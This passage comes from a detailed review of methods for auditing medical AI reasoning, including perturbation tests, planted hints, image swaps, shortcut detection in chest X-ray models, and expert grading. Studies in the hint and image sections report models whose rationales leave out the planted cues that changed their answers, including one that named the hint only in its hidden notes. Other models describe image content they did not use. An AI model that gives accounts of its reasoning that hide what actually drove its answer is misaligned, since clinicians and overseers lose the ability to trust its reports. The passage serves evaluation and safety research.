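Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used perturbation to test models' explanations. They gave 150 MedQA questions to six language models, which had to answer and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then removed one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their causal faithfulness score for a question is

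score = (cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (all cited concepts).

The worked example is about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands. Removing the facial features or the mother's substance use didn't change the answer. Removing any of the other three did, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60.

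Across all six models, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. The score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts, then explain them in plausible clinical language.

The newborn case shows why the score doesn't establish this. Without the facial features, the heart defect still points to DiGeorge syndrome, so a good doctor who had used those features might well keep the same answer. Exam questions often include several findings that support one diagnosis. If three findings are each enough on their own, removing them one at a time gives a score of zero, even for someone who weighed all three.

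The published summary of the case doesn't mention the two concepts that came from the model's own reasoning, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, except that low parathyroid hormone is one of the answer options. The example doesn't show what text the researchers removed for these concepts. If they removed nothing relevant, the change in the answer was noise, and if they removed that answer option, the model had to choose another.

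*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each reasoning step had to quote the part of the question it relied on, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The researchers describe this as a lower bound on the steps' influence because removing one quotation at a time misses the combined effect of steps that work together. A review, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), raises the same objection, that the test can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information still in the question.

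Removing findings in groups would also help. If the answer stays the same when each cited finding is removed alone but changes when all of them are removed together, they probably mattered jointly. Replacing a finding, as with the patient's weight in the heparin question, is often better than removal because the new value points to a different answer instead of just leaving information out.

### Unstable answers look faithful

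Redundant evidence lowers the score, but unstable answers raise it. A model that picks at random among five options every time it sees a question would have an 80% chance of changing its answer after each removal, so its average score would be 0.80. It would rate as far more faithful than any of the six models, even though it used none of the concepts it cited.

Bolla and colleagues measured instability separately by paraphrasing each question three times, but they did not subtract it from the score. Their results allow a rough comparison:

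| Model | Answers changed when a cited concept was removed | Answers changed by a paraphrase | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% | +9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33% | 14% | +19 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% | −1 |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% | +13 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% | −23 |

On average, the models changed about 22% of their answers after a paraphrase, nearly as many as after the removal of a concept they had cited. OpenBioLLM changed its answer almost twice as often after a paraphrase as after a removal. The comparison is rough because a full paraphrase alters more text than a deletion, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. In the newborn case, one paraphrase appears to replace the small jaw and cleft palate with "distinct facial features", and GPT-4o-mini then switched to a different genetic disorder.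 A fair control would delete an irrelevant phrase of the same length.

Instability could also explain the correctness paradox. A model that is nearly evenly split between two options is more likely to be wrong, and more likely to switch answers after any edit. Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that less consistent answers went with higher scores (a correlation of −0.47). MedGemma scored 0.90 on the questions it answered least consistently. This correlation would appear if the score were largely measuring instability. Bolla and colleagues take it as a warning that consistent answers may rest on stable shortcuts, which is also possible.

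The results from Afolabi and colleagues fit this explanation. They report that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and interpret this as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. But the wrong answers were easier to change, and the two rates have different denominators. ChatGPT-5 first got 92 questions right and 8 wrong, and the published figures imply that removals spoiled roughly 5% of the right answers and corrected about a third of the wrong ones. That is a net loss of correct answers, and accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

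The sizes of both errors are unknown, so 23.3% could be above or below the true share of cited concepts that the models used. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give the share of answers with bad reasons. Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. But when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%. Much of the difference between models' lists may therefore come from wording, or from which few concepts each list happened to include.

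### Editing the reasoning itself

An auditor can also edit the model's rationale instead of the case. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position, Not Provenance* with two small medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and a 4-billion-parameter MedGemma, on questions about radiology images. They changed one clinical detail in each rationale, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, and kept the image the same. A separate language model worked out in advance what answer each edited rationale implied.

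When the researchers presented the edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med moved to the implied answer in 33.3% of eligible cases and MedGemma in 55.9%. Paraphrased rationales changed only 1.7% and 2.8% of answers, so general instability does not explain these shifts. When the researchers instead placed the same text where the model's own reasoning would normally go and had the model continue from it, the figures rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. An auditor using only the first method would have concluded that LLaVA-Med's answers mostly did not depend on its rationales, the opposite of the conclusion from the second method alone. Edits to the side of the body had much less effect. Even with the second method, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of them and MedGemma 47.4%.

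A model that follows its rationale is not necessarily safe. When the edits were presented as outside evidence, MedGemma changed 172 of the 374 answers it had previously got right, even though it still had the correct image. The test shows that written text can steer the answer, but not whether the original rationale was sound or what led the model to write it.

### Planted hints

Another way to test faithfulness is to give a model a bad reason for choosing an answer and check whether its rationale mentions that reason. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading cues to prompts, such as a suggested answer or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the rationales didn't mention them.

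Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a larger version with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 general and scientific questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. Some hints cited a Stanford professor, and others cited a supposed answer key or a supposed earlier answer from the model itself. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases, and an AI judge found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across hint types, it was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before.

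These percentages depend heavily on the method of measurement. With a different automatic classifier, the overall rate for the same cases was 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, compared with 39% in an earlier study by other researchers. Young suggests that more explicit hints may account for part of the gap. The rate also depends on which text the auditor reads. By a cruder keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' working notes referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of their final responses did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

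Young counted every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint and did not subtract a control rate. Some models would have switched answers after any added sentence, and a few of those switches would have landed on the hinted option by chance. In those cases, a rationale that omits the hint may be faithful.

Some models do worse on the same test in medicine. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of cases, but still followed it. Failing to mention the hint is more troubling than following it, because a system built to follow instructions has some reason to treat such a line as reliable.

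When the hint named the correct option, ChatGPT-5's accuracy rose from 92% to 100%. About eight in every 100 correct answers therefore depended on the hint. These are some of the clearest cases of being right for the wrong reason, because the auditor knows what the wrong reason was. The hint may also have determined many of the other 92, even though ChatGPT-5 could have answered them correctly without it.

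Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to chest X-rays in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. They altered the text of questions, for example by adding a fake radiologist's opinion or leaking an answer, and altered the images by drawing a box on them. They then graded six models' explanations on clinical accuracy, on acknowledging what had influenced the answer, and on whether the tone of confidence was appropriate. Text cues changed the explanations more than visual cues did. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on acknowledging influences and open models scored 1.4%, even though some of the open models matched the proprietary ones in accuracy.

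Four radiologists checked the automatic grading. Their ratings agreed well with it on whether the model credited what influenced its answer (a rank correlation of 0.67), moderately on clinical accuracy (0.39) and hardly at all on confidence (0.09). The 25.0% and 1.4% figures are therefore better supported than the other scores. But they measure responses to planted cues, so they are weak evidence of how often a model relies on cues that occur naturally in X-rays.

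### Swapping the image

Swapping an image for another tests whether the answer depends on what the image shows. In a different study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) gave three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, 400 medical questions, once each with the real image, a blank grey one, and a random image from the same benchmark. They also searched the rationales for visual claims that went beyond the question's wording, such as "the liver appears normal in size". Their hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses that make such a claim and whose answer is the same with the real and the random image.

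The rate was between 38% and 43% of all responses for the three versions. Among responses with a visual claim, 53% to 61% kept the same answer. In one case, a model noted that a chest X-ray is a poor way to examine the liver, then described the liver in the X-ray as normal, just as it had with the original abdominal scan.

That example is hard to defend, but the overall rate includes many cases that may be harmless, because a random image often has the same correct answer as the original. Suppose every question is yes-or-no, and "yes" is correct for half the images. A model that read every image perfectly would give the same answer to two random images half the time. If it also described what it saw each time, its hallucinated visual reasoning rate would be 50%, higher than that of any model Zafar and colleagues tested. Their claim that unchanged answers "ignore image content entirely" therefore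 goes beyond the evidence. Consistent with this objection, the rate was lowest on PMC-VQA, where questions have four options and chance agreement is rarer.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a second image that changes the correct answer. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2025) has 176 pairs of radiology images chosen this way. Each pair has one question with two options, and a different option is correct for each image, so a model that gives the same answer to both images gets exactly one right. A radiologist checked every question.

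This design shows how many correct answers a model would also have given if the image had shown the opposite. GPT-4o answered 56.25% of the 352 questions correctly, or 198, but got both images right in only 33 pairs. The other 132 correct answers, two-thirds of the total, came from pairs in which it gave the same answer for both images. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model tested, got 218 questions right, and about half of them came from such pairs.

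These shares don't apply to ordinary X-rays, because Sepehri and colleagues selected pairs of images that a common medical image encoder represents as nearly identical, which makes them unusually hard for models to tell apart. Some of the repeated answers may have occurred because the model used the image but missed the difference. The models tested are also old. The design is worth copying with ordinary cases and current systems.

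### When stable answers are a warning

Choosing models whose answers stay the same under paraphrase may make perturbation results easier to interpret, but it can favour models that ignore the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) show this risk in *Consistent but Dangerous*. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, paraphrased each question several times, and also asked it without the image. They labelled an answer "dangerous" if it stayed the same under every paraphrase and when the image was missing.

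On PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays, the radiology model LLaVA-Rad changed its answer on only 1.5% of questions when they were reworded. The other 98.5% were all classed as "dangerous". Its accuracy was 82.6%, but "yes" was the correct answer to 81% of the questions, so always answering "yes" would have done almost as well. The model would have looked good on checks of both accuracy and consistency, and its high confidence would have raised no alarm.

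Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the less often a model changed its answers when questions were paraphrased, the more of its answers were "dangerous" (a correlation of −0.89). Part of this follows from the definition, because only answers that are stable under paraphrase can qualify. MedGemma changed its answer on 81.7% of PadChest questions, so at most 18.3% could have been "dangerous". Looking only at the stable answers is more informative. Without the image, about half of MedGemma's stable PadChest answers stayed the same, compared with all of LLaVA-Rad's. After MedGemma was trained to be more consistent, its share rose to between 80% and 95%, so the concern remains even when only stable answers are counted.

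As with any test that removes the image, an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the X-ray when it had one. Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore also swapped in other patients' X-rays. Between 78% and 97% of the "dangerous" answers stayed the same after the swaps, compared with 26% to 77% of the stable answers that had changed when the image was removed. Many of the replacement X-rays would have had the same correct answer, a weakness shared by the random swaps in the work of Zafar and colleagues. The model should also answer "no" when the finding is absent from an otherwise similar image before a stable "yes" counts as evidence that it read the X-ray.

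## Finding shortcuts in image classifiers that give no reasons

Many clinical models output only a label or a probability, such as a 90% chance of a collapsed lung. Because they give no reasons, an auditor has to work out what determined the answer by comparing outputs across images, editing the images, or examining the numbers inside the model. Most of these tests require the auditor to suspect a particular cue first.

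### Listing the suspect cues

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tried three ways of finding groups of cases on which a model does badly. Clinicians can decide in advance which kinds of case matter and label them all. They can also read through the model's mistakes and look for common features. Alternatively, software can cluster images that the model represents similarly and flag the clusters with high error rates.

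A radiologist found one of the best-known medical shortcuts by reviewing the errors of a copy of CheXNet, an early chest X-ray model. Many of the collapsed lungs the model had missed had no chest drain. Clustering showed the same pattern: 84% of the collapsed lungs in a low-error cluster had a drain, compared with 17% in a high-error cluster. But on a set of bone X-rays, clustering barely separated images with metal hardware from those without, so an automatic search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

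Some cues are hard for people to think of. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to tell a New York hospital's emergency X-rays from its ward X-rays, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers then inspected the images and found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so a pneumonia model could have benefited from telling the departments apart. Hospital records may not expose such cues, because sorting cases by recorded attributes can't reveal failures caused by differences in the image signal that nobody logged (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026).

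Newer methods automate part of the search. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an AI agent picked out the features that looked like shortcuts for detecting a collapsed lung. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the top concepts it used was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. The researchers call this an obvious shortcut, but it may not be one if the hospital wants "abnormal" to include patients with a pacemaker.

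Researchers can also search the data for shortcuts before any diagnostic model exists. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each look for one image property, after a test certifies that they can find it. The networks could tell COVID-19 X-rays from others by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. A model trained on COVIDx could therefore have used sharpness and contrast as a shortcut, though this doesn't show that any model did.

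### Comparing cases with and without the cue

The next step is to label the cue in a test set and compare the model's performance with and without it. Most studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The copy of CheXNet had an AUC of 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues split the cases by treatment and found an AUC of 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the cases had drains, the treated cases dominated the overall score. The model did worse on untreated patients, for whom a collapsed lung can be fatal.

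A gap like this doesn't prove that the model used the cue, because one group may be harder to classify. The same researchers examined a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, a gap that could exist just because subtle fractures are harder to detect.

Labelling the cue in healthy patients as well makes the comparison more informative. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, did this for classifiers trained on the internal features of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. The AUC for a collapsed lung was 0.840 among X-rays with a drain and 0.812 among those without. A model that detected only drains would score 0.5 within each group, where every image has the same drain status. Detecting drains could help only when the groups are combined, and combining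 them did not improve the AUC, which was 0.839 for all the X-rays together.

That apparently reassuring result depends on the accuracy of the drain labels. Another model had produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and it labelled 46% of their X-rays as showing a drain. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found a drain in three that were labelled as having none. Errors like these mix X-rays with and without drains, which can hide a real difference between the two groups.

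Balancing groups for a suspected shortcut can also help explain other gaps in performance. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that a model's AUC for collapsed lungs differed significantly between men and women. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the two groups for chest drains, and they attribute a large part of it to the drain shortcut.

### How many correct detections depend on the drain

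Detection rates can be converted into a wrong-reason rate with one assumption, but AUCs can't be converted directly. For example, if 80 of 100 collapsed lungs have a drain, and a model detects 90% of those (72) and 60% of the other 20 (12), it detects 84 in all. The assumption is that without their drains, the model would have detected the 80 drained lungs at the same 60% rate, finding 48 instead of 72. The difference of 24, or 29% of the 84 detections, depends on the drain.

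In general, if *d* is the share of cases with the cue, *s*₁ the detection rate with it and *s*₀ the rate without it, then

share of correct detections that depend on the cue = *d*(*s*₁ − *s*₀) ÷ [*d* *s*₁ + (1 − *d*)*s*₀].

The detection rates in this example are invented. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also report the figures 0.90 and 0.60, but those are positive predictive values (the share of the model's alarms that were correct), so putting them into the formula would be a mistake.

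The 24 are the detections that would disappear without the drain. The model may also have used the drain in some of the other 48, even though the lung alone would have been enough. The calculation leaves out healthy patients, some of whom the model may have correctly cleared only because they had no drain.

The assumption is that drained lungs would otherwise be as easy to detect as undrained ones. It could fail in either direction. Doctors tend to drain large collapses, which are easier to see, but a drain that has been working for a while leaves less air to see. The answer is sensitive to this:

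| Detection rate of the 80 drained lungs if they had no drain | Detections that depend on the drain | Share of the 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 48% |
| 60% | 24 | 29% |
| 75% | 12 | 14% |
| 90% | 0 | 0% |

To check the assumption, an auditor can measure each collapse, preferably on a CT scan, and compare drained and undrained lungs with collapses of similar size. Suppose the model detects 9 of the 10 large undrained collapses and 3 of the 10 small ones, and only 20 of the 80 drained lungs have a large collapse. At the undrained rates, it would find 18 of the 20 large ones and 18 of the 60 small ones, for a total of 36 instead of the 48 estimated without accounting for size. The drain would then account for 36 of the 84 detections, or 43%. The patient's position and the quality of the image can also affect how hard a collapse is to detect, so the auditor should compare those too.

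*Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* describes a collection of 6,434 X-rays of patients lying down, annotated for chest tubes and for the size of any lung collapse, which helps separate the effect of tubes from that of size. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet did poorly on collapses without a tube in every size group, and notably better as the proportion with tubes rose. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why CheXNet struggles with collapses that have no tube.

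Evidence on products now in use is scarce. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (Nakamura, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested CXR-AID, commercial software from Fujifilm that the University of Tokyo Hospital has used since 2023. The researchers weren't looking for shortcuts, but they reported the counts needed for the calculation. The software detected 34 of 50 collapsed lungs with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of 64 without one (66%). By the formula, the tube accounts for about one of the 76 detections, or 2%.

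This result favors CXR-AID, with two reservations. In a sample this small, the true difference could be as large as 20 percentage points, in which case ten of the 76 detections (13%) would depend on the tube. Detection also varied with the size of the collapse. The software caught 97.4% of those more than 35 mm deep and 44.9% of the rest. Nakamura and colleagues didn't compare collapses with and without tubes within each size group, so if the drained collapses were smaller, the software could have relied on tubes to some extent and still detected both kinds at similar rates.

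### Testing at outside hospitals

A model that relies on a cue that predicts disease only at its training hospital should do worse at other hospitals. Zech and colleagues tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on those two sets combined.

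A network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from the NIH alone. The combined score was higher because telling the hospitals apart also raised it. The network's lower score of 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana is therefore not evidence that it was worse at recognising pneumonia there. An auditor with data from two sites can check for a combined score well above the score at either site, without needing a third.

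A more extreme case arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all the negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model using 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. It did very well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its performance on images from Spanish hospitals. Simpler models did no better. The drop persisted when the researchers counted as positive only Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling is unlikely to explain it.

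Outside tests miss any shortcut that also works in the outside data. DeGrave and colleagues found that their model relied partly on how patients were positioned, which differed between positive and negative X-rays in the outside data too. They concluded that only a minority of the model's performance came from real signs of the disease. That is plausible, but they measured only the half of performance that disappeared in the outside test, which isn't the same as half of the correct answers. Chest drains are a clearer example because hospitals everywhere use them. A model that detects drains could pass an outside test and still fail on untreated patients.

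### Looking for the cue inside the model

An auditor with access to a model's internal features can freeze them and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the cue from them. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about the cue, though the model may not use it. A failed probe may mean that the information is missing.

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) devised a way to test whether a model uses the information about a patient that its features contain. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs while a second output predicted the patient's age. By changing the strength and direction of the second output's influence on training, they could increase or decrease the information about age in the shared features. They trained 125 models, five at each of 25 settings. For each model,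 they measured how accurately a probe could predict age and how much the model's detection and false-alarm rates varied with age. If performance becomes more uneven across ages as the features contain more information about age, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

On the original data, the strength of age encoding had a weak but statistically significant correlation with unevenness (0.22). The researchers then removed some patients from the training data so that those with fluid were on average 11.2 years older than those without, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they instead balanced the ages, there was no significant correlation.

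The same experiment shows that a probe reveals little on its own. Brown and colleagues compared models from which a probe could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on the balanced data and by 47% per decade in the models trained on the skewed data.

The test can also suggest that a shortcut isn't the cause of a model's uneven performance. A skin model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, and its features carried a lot of information about age, but changing that information made no significant difference to the performance gap. Brown and colleagues concluded that the cause didn't appear to be a shortcut. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the correlation between age information and the gap was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that they had counted as a shortcut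 in the chest X-rays.

Age can be a legitimate clue, so Brown and colleagues count its influence as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving performance. Their result therefore doesn't show how many answers were reached for bad reasons. The method also requires training many versions of a model, which a developer can do but a hospital that has bought a finished product can't.

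Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 probes at successive depths of MedCLIP's image network, trained each to detect disease, and tracked how confident the predictions became. Earlier work with artificial cues had found that compact ones, such as a red square, raise confidence in the later layers. Confidence about collapsed lungs also rose late, which the researchers take as a sign that the model uses the drain as a shortcut. But it rose for collapsed lungs without a drain too, so the model may be recognising the disease itself in its later layers.

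### Editing the cue in or out

Editing the cue tests its effect on the same patient, so the comparison isn't skewed by some cases being harder than others. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin with surgical ink. The approved device they tested correctly classified 84.1% of the harmless moles without ink and 45.8% with it. It detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

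In these figures, the wrong-reason rate depends heavily on which photographs an audit covers. With ink, the device classified 72 lesions correctly, and only one of those answers, the extra melanoma, clearly depended on the ink. Without ink, it classified 112 correctly, but at least 41 of those were moles that it would have called melanoma if someone had marked the skin. If relying on the absence of ink counts as a bad reason, the rate is about 1% for the marked photographs and at least 37% for the unmarked ones. An audit of only the detected melanomas would have missed nearly all of the answers that were right for the wrong reason.

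Winkler and colleagues also removed the ink by cropping the marked photographs closely around the lesion. The device then classified 97.2% of the moles as benign, compared with 84.1% in the original photographs without ink. Cropping also changes the framing, so a fair control would crop the unmarked photographs too.

DeGrave and colleagues did include a control. X-rays usually carry a small marker showing the patient's left or right side, and the marker's style differed between their sources. They swapped the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a negative one, then compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. The marker swap's effect on the negative image was large enough to turn a predicted probability of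 0.1% into 99.9%.

Marker swaps like these show that a model can use a cue, but estimating how often it does requires repeating the edit on a representative sample of correct answers. For chest drains, an auditor would remove the drain from the image in each of the 72 detected cases in the worked example, make a control edit of similar size elsewhere in the image, and count how many detections each type of edit reversed. The hard part is removing the drain without leaving traces or altering the signs of the collapsed lung.

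### Planting a known shortcut

A test that finds no shortcut is reassuring only if it would have found one that was there. Researchers can check this by building a shortcut into the training data and running the same test. Brown and colleagues did this by skewing the ages in the training data, and their test responded strongly.

Zech and colleagues did the same for the outside-hospital test. They assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The gap between the two hospitals and Indiana grew with the planted shortcut, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too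 few to reveal a small effect.

Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, planted the drain shortcut in current models by training them on data in which three-quarters of the X-rays with a collapsed lung showed a drain and three-quarters of the other X-rays did not. They then tested the models separately on X-rays where the presence or absence of a drain was a correct clue and on X-rays where it was misleading, meaning those with a collapsed lung but no drain, or a drain but no collapsed lung.

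| Model | AUC where the drain is a correct clue | AUC where it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, trained in full | 0.995 | 0.23 |
| MedSigLIP, with only the final layers trained | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedImageInsight, with only the final layers trained | 0.90 | 0.64 |

DenseNet is the type of network that Zech and DeGrave used. Its AUC of 0.23 means that, given a collapsed lung without a drain and an uncollapsed lung with one, it gave the wrong patient the higher score 77% of the time. The other two classifiers start from large pretrained image models and did better, but still relied heavily on the drain. DenseNet had also learned something about the disease. When Kina and Petersen adjusted its scores separately for patients with and without a drain, its AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 where the drain is misleading, though it fell from 0.995 to 0.73 where the drain is a correct clue.

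These results are little help in estimating how often a deployed model relies on drains, because Kina and Petersen chose the strength of the association. They also kept only X-rays that an automatic drain detector had scored very high or very low, so the drains were probably easier to see than usual, and a test that detects this planted shortcut might miss a fainter one.

### Why heat maps alone are weak evidence

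Heat maps, like those that exposed the source tag in the horse photographs, are good at suggesting which cues a classifier may be using. The maps that DeGrave and colleagues drew often highlighted the side markers, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders, which suggested edits to try. Those edits proved that these features mattered. For example, moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray raised its COVID-19 score more than nearly all of 1,000 random edits did.

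A heat map shows where a model found something but not what it found. CXR-AID detects three kinds of abnormality and displays them all on one heat map, without labelling which is which. In one case from Nakamura and colleagues, a patient had a large pocket of trapped air in the upper right lung, next to a cloudy area. The software highlighted the correct region, but specialists who compared the heat map with the CT scan counted the collapse as missed because the map didn't separate the air from the cloudiness. Likewise, a chest drain often lies over the collapsed lung it is treating, so a bright patch there could be a response to either the drain or the collapse.

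*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to compare a disease model's heat maps with those of a model that predicts a suspect attribute. The researchers had already used this comparison to argue that Alzheimer's classifiers exploit sex and race in brain scans, even where people can't see the cues. Overlapping maps make a shortcut more plausible, but two models can use the same region for different purposes.

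Some cues have no particular location. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 squares and found that a network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of 36 squares, on average. Scanner settings or image compression may leave traces across the whole image, including the lungs. If a pneumonia model relied on such traces, its heat map could highlight the lungs, and a radiologist would have no reason to object.

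## Auditing written reasoning with experts

In an expert audit, clinicians read the rationales for a sample of a model's correct answers and report what share of those rationales are unsound. Many reviews cover only incorrect answers. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that GPT-5 and three other models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. A physician and a medical student reviewed the incorrect responses, so the review left out about 764 correct responses from GPT-5.

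### Running an audit

The auditor should draw the sample at random from the correct answers. *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could detect heart attacks in electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity. Two clinicians graded 40 of GPT-4o's explanations, ten each from true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. This is a good way to collect examples of failure, but half the sample consists of wrong answers. The correct half is also unrepresentative, because it was split evenly between people who were having a heart attack and people who were not, while about six in seven of the model's correct answers concerned people who were not. An auditor who samples by group has to weight the results by each group's share of all correct answers.

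Next, the auditor splits each rationale into parts small enough to grade. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026), physicians labelled 305 segments, each about 40 words long, from reasoning on 40 urology cases. They rated 52% correct, 24% incorrect and 23% uncertain. The researchers grouped the uncertain segments with the incorrect ones, which doubled the share of problem segments to 48%. Jiang and colleagues recommend recording uncertain ratings as indeterminate, with a reason, and reporting how many there were.

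The grading standard should exist before anyone reads the model's output. For each case, it should list the findings that matter, the acceptable alternatives and the dangerous mistakes. Jiang and colleagues add two useful rules. Graders should judge a rationale only on the evidence the model had at the time, and they should record each underlying error once, even if it lowers several scores, so that one misread scan isn't counted as three separate flaws.

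Graders who know that an answer is right may be too generous to the argument for it. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) includes a protocol that prompts an AI judge to score the quality of the reasoning before the official answer is revealed, and then to grade the potential for harm. The same order would suit human graders. They still need the official explanation eventually, because without it they may repeat the model's misreading of an image.

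Two people should grade every rationale independently, then settle their disagreements. In *MedEvo* (2026), which describes a method for repairing faulty medical rationales, the reviewers settled theirs by discussion. *MedEvo* calculates agreement from the ratings given before the discussion, which is the right choice because graders tend to agree after they have talked.

Finally, the auditor should grade how much each error matters. The clearest example is *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which collected 237 solutions to very hard physics problems from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disputes without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6%) contained an error.

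Yeadon and colleagues then checked how each error affected the solution. Eight were in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to affect the answer. Only two errors, in 1.3% of the correct solutions, undermined the argument for the answer. One was in a question about whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model answered "down" and gave the fall in amplitude as the reason. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

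### How well graders agree

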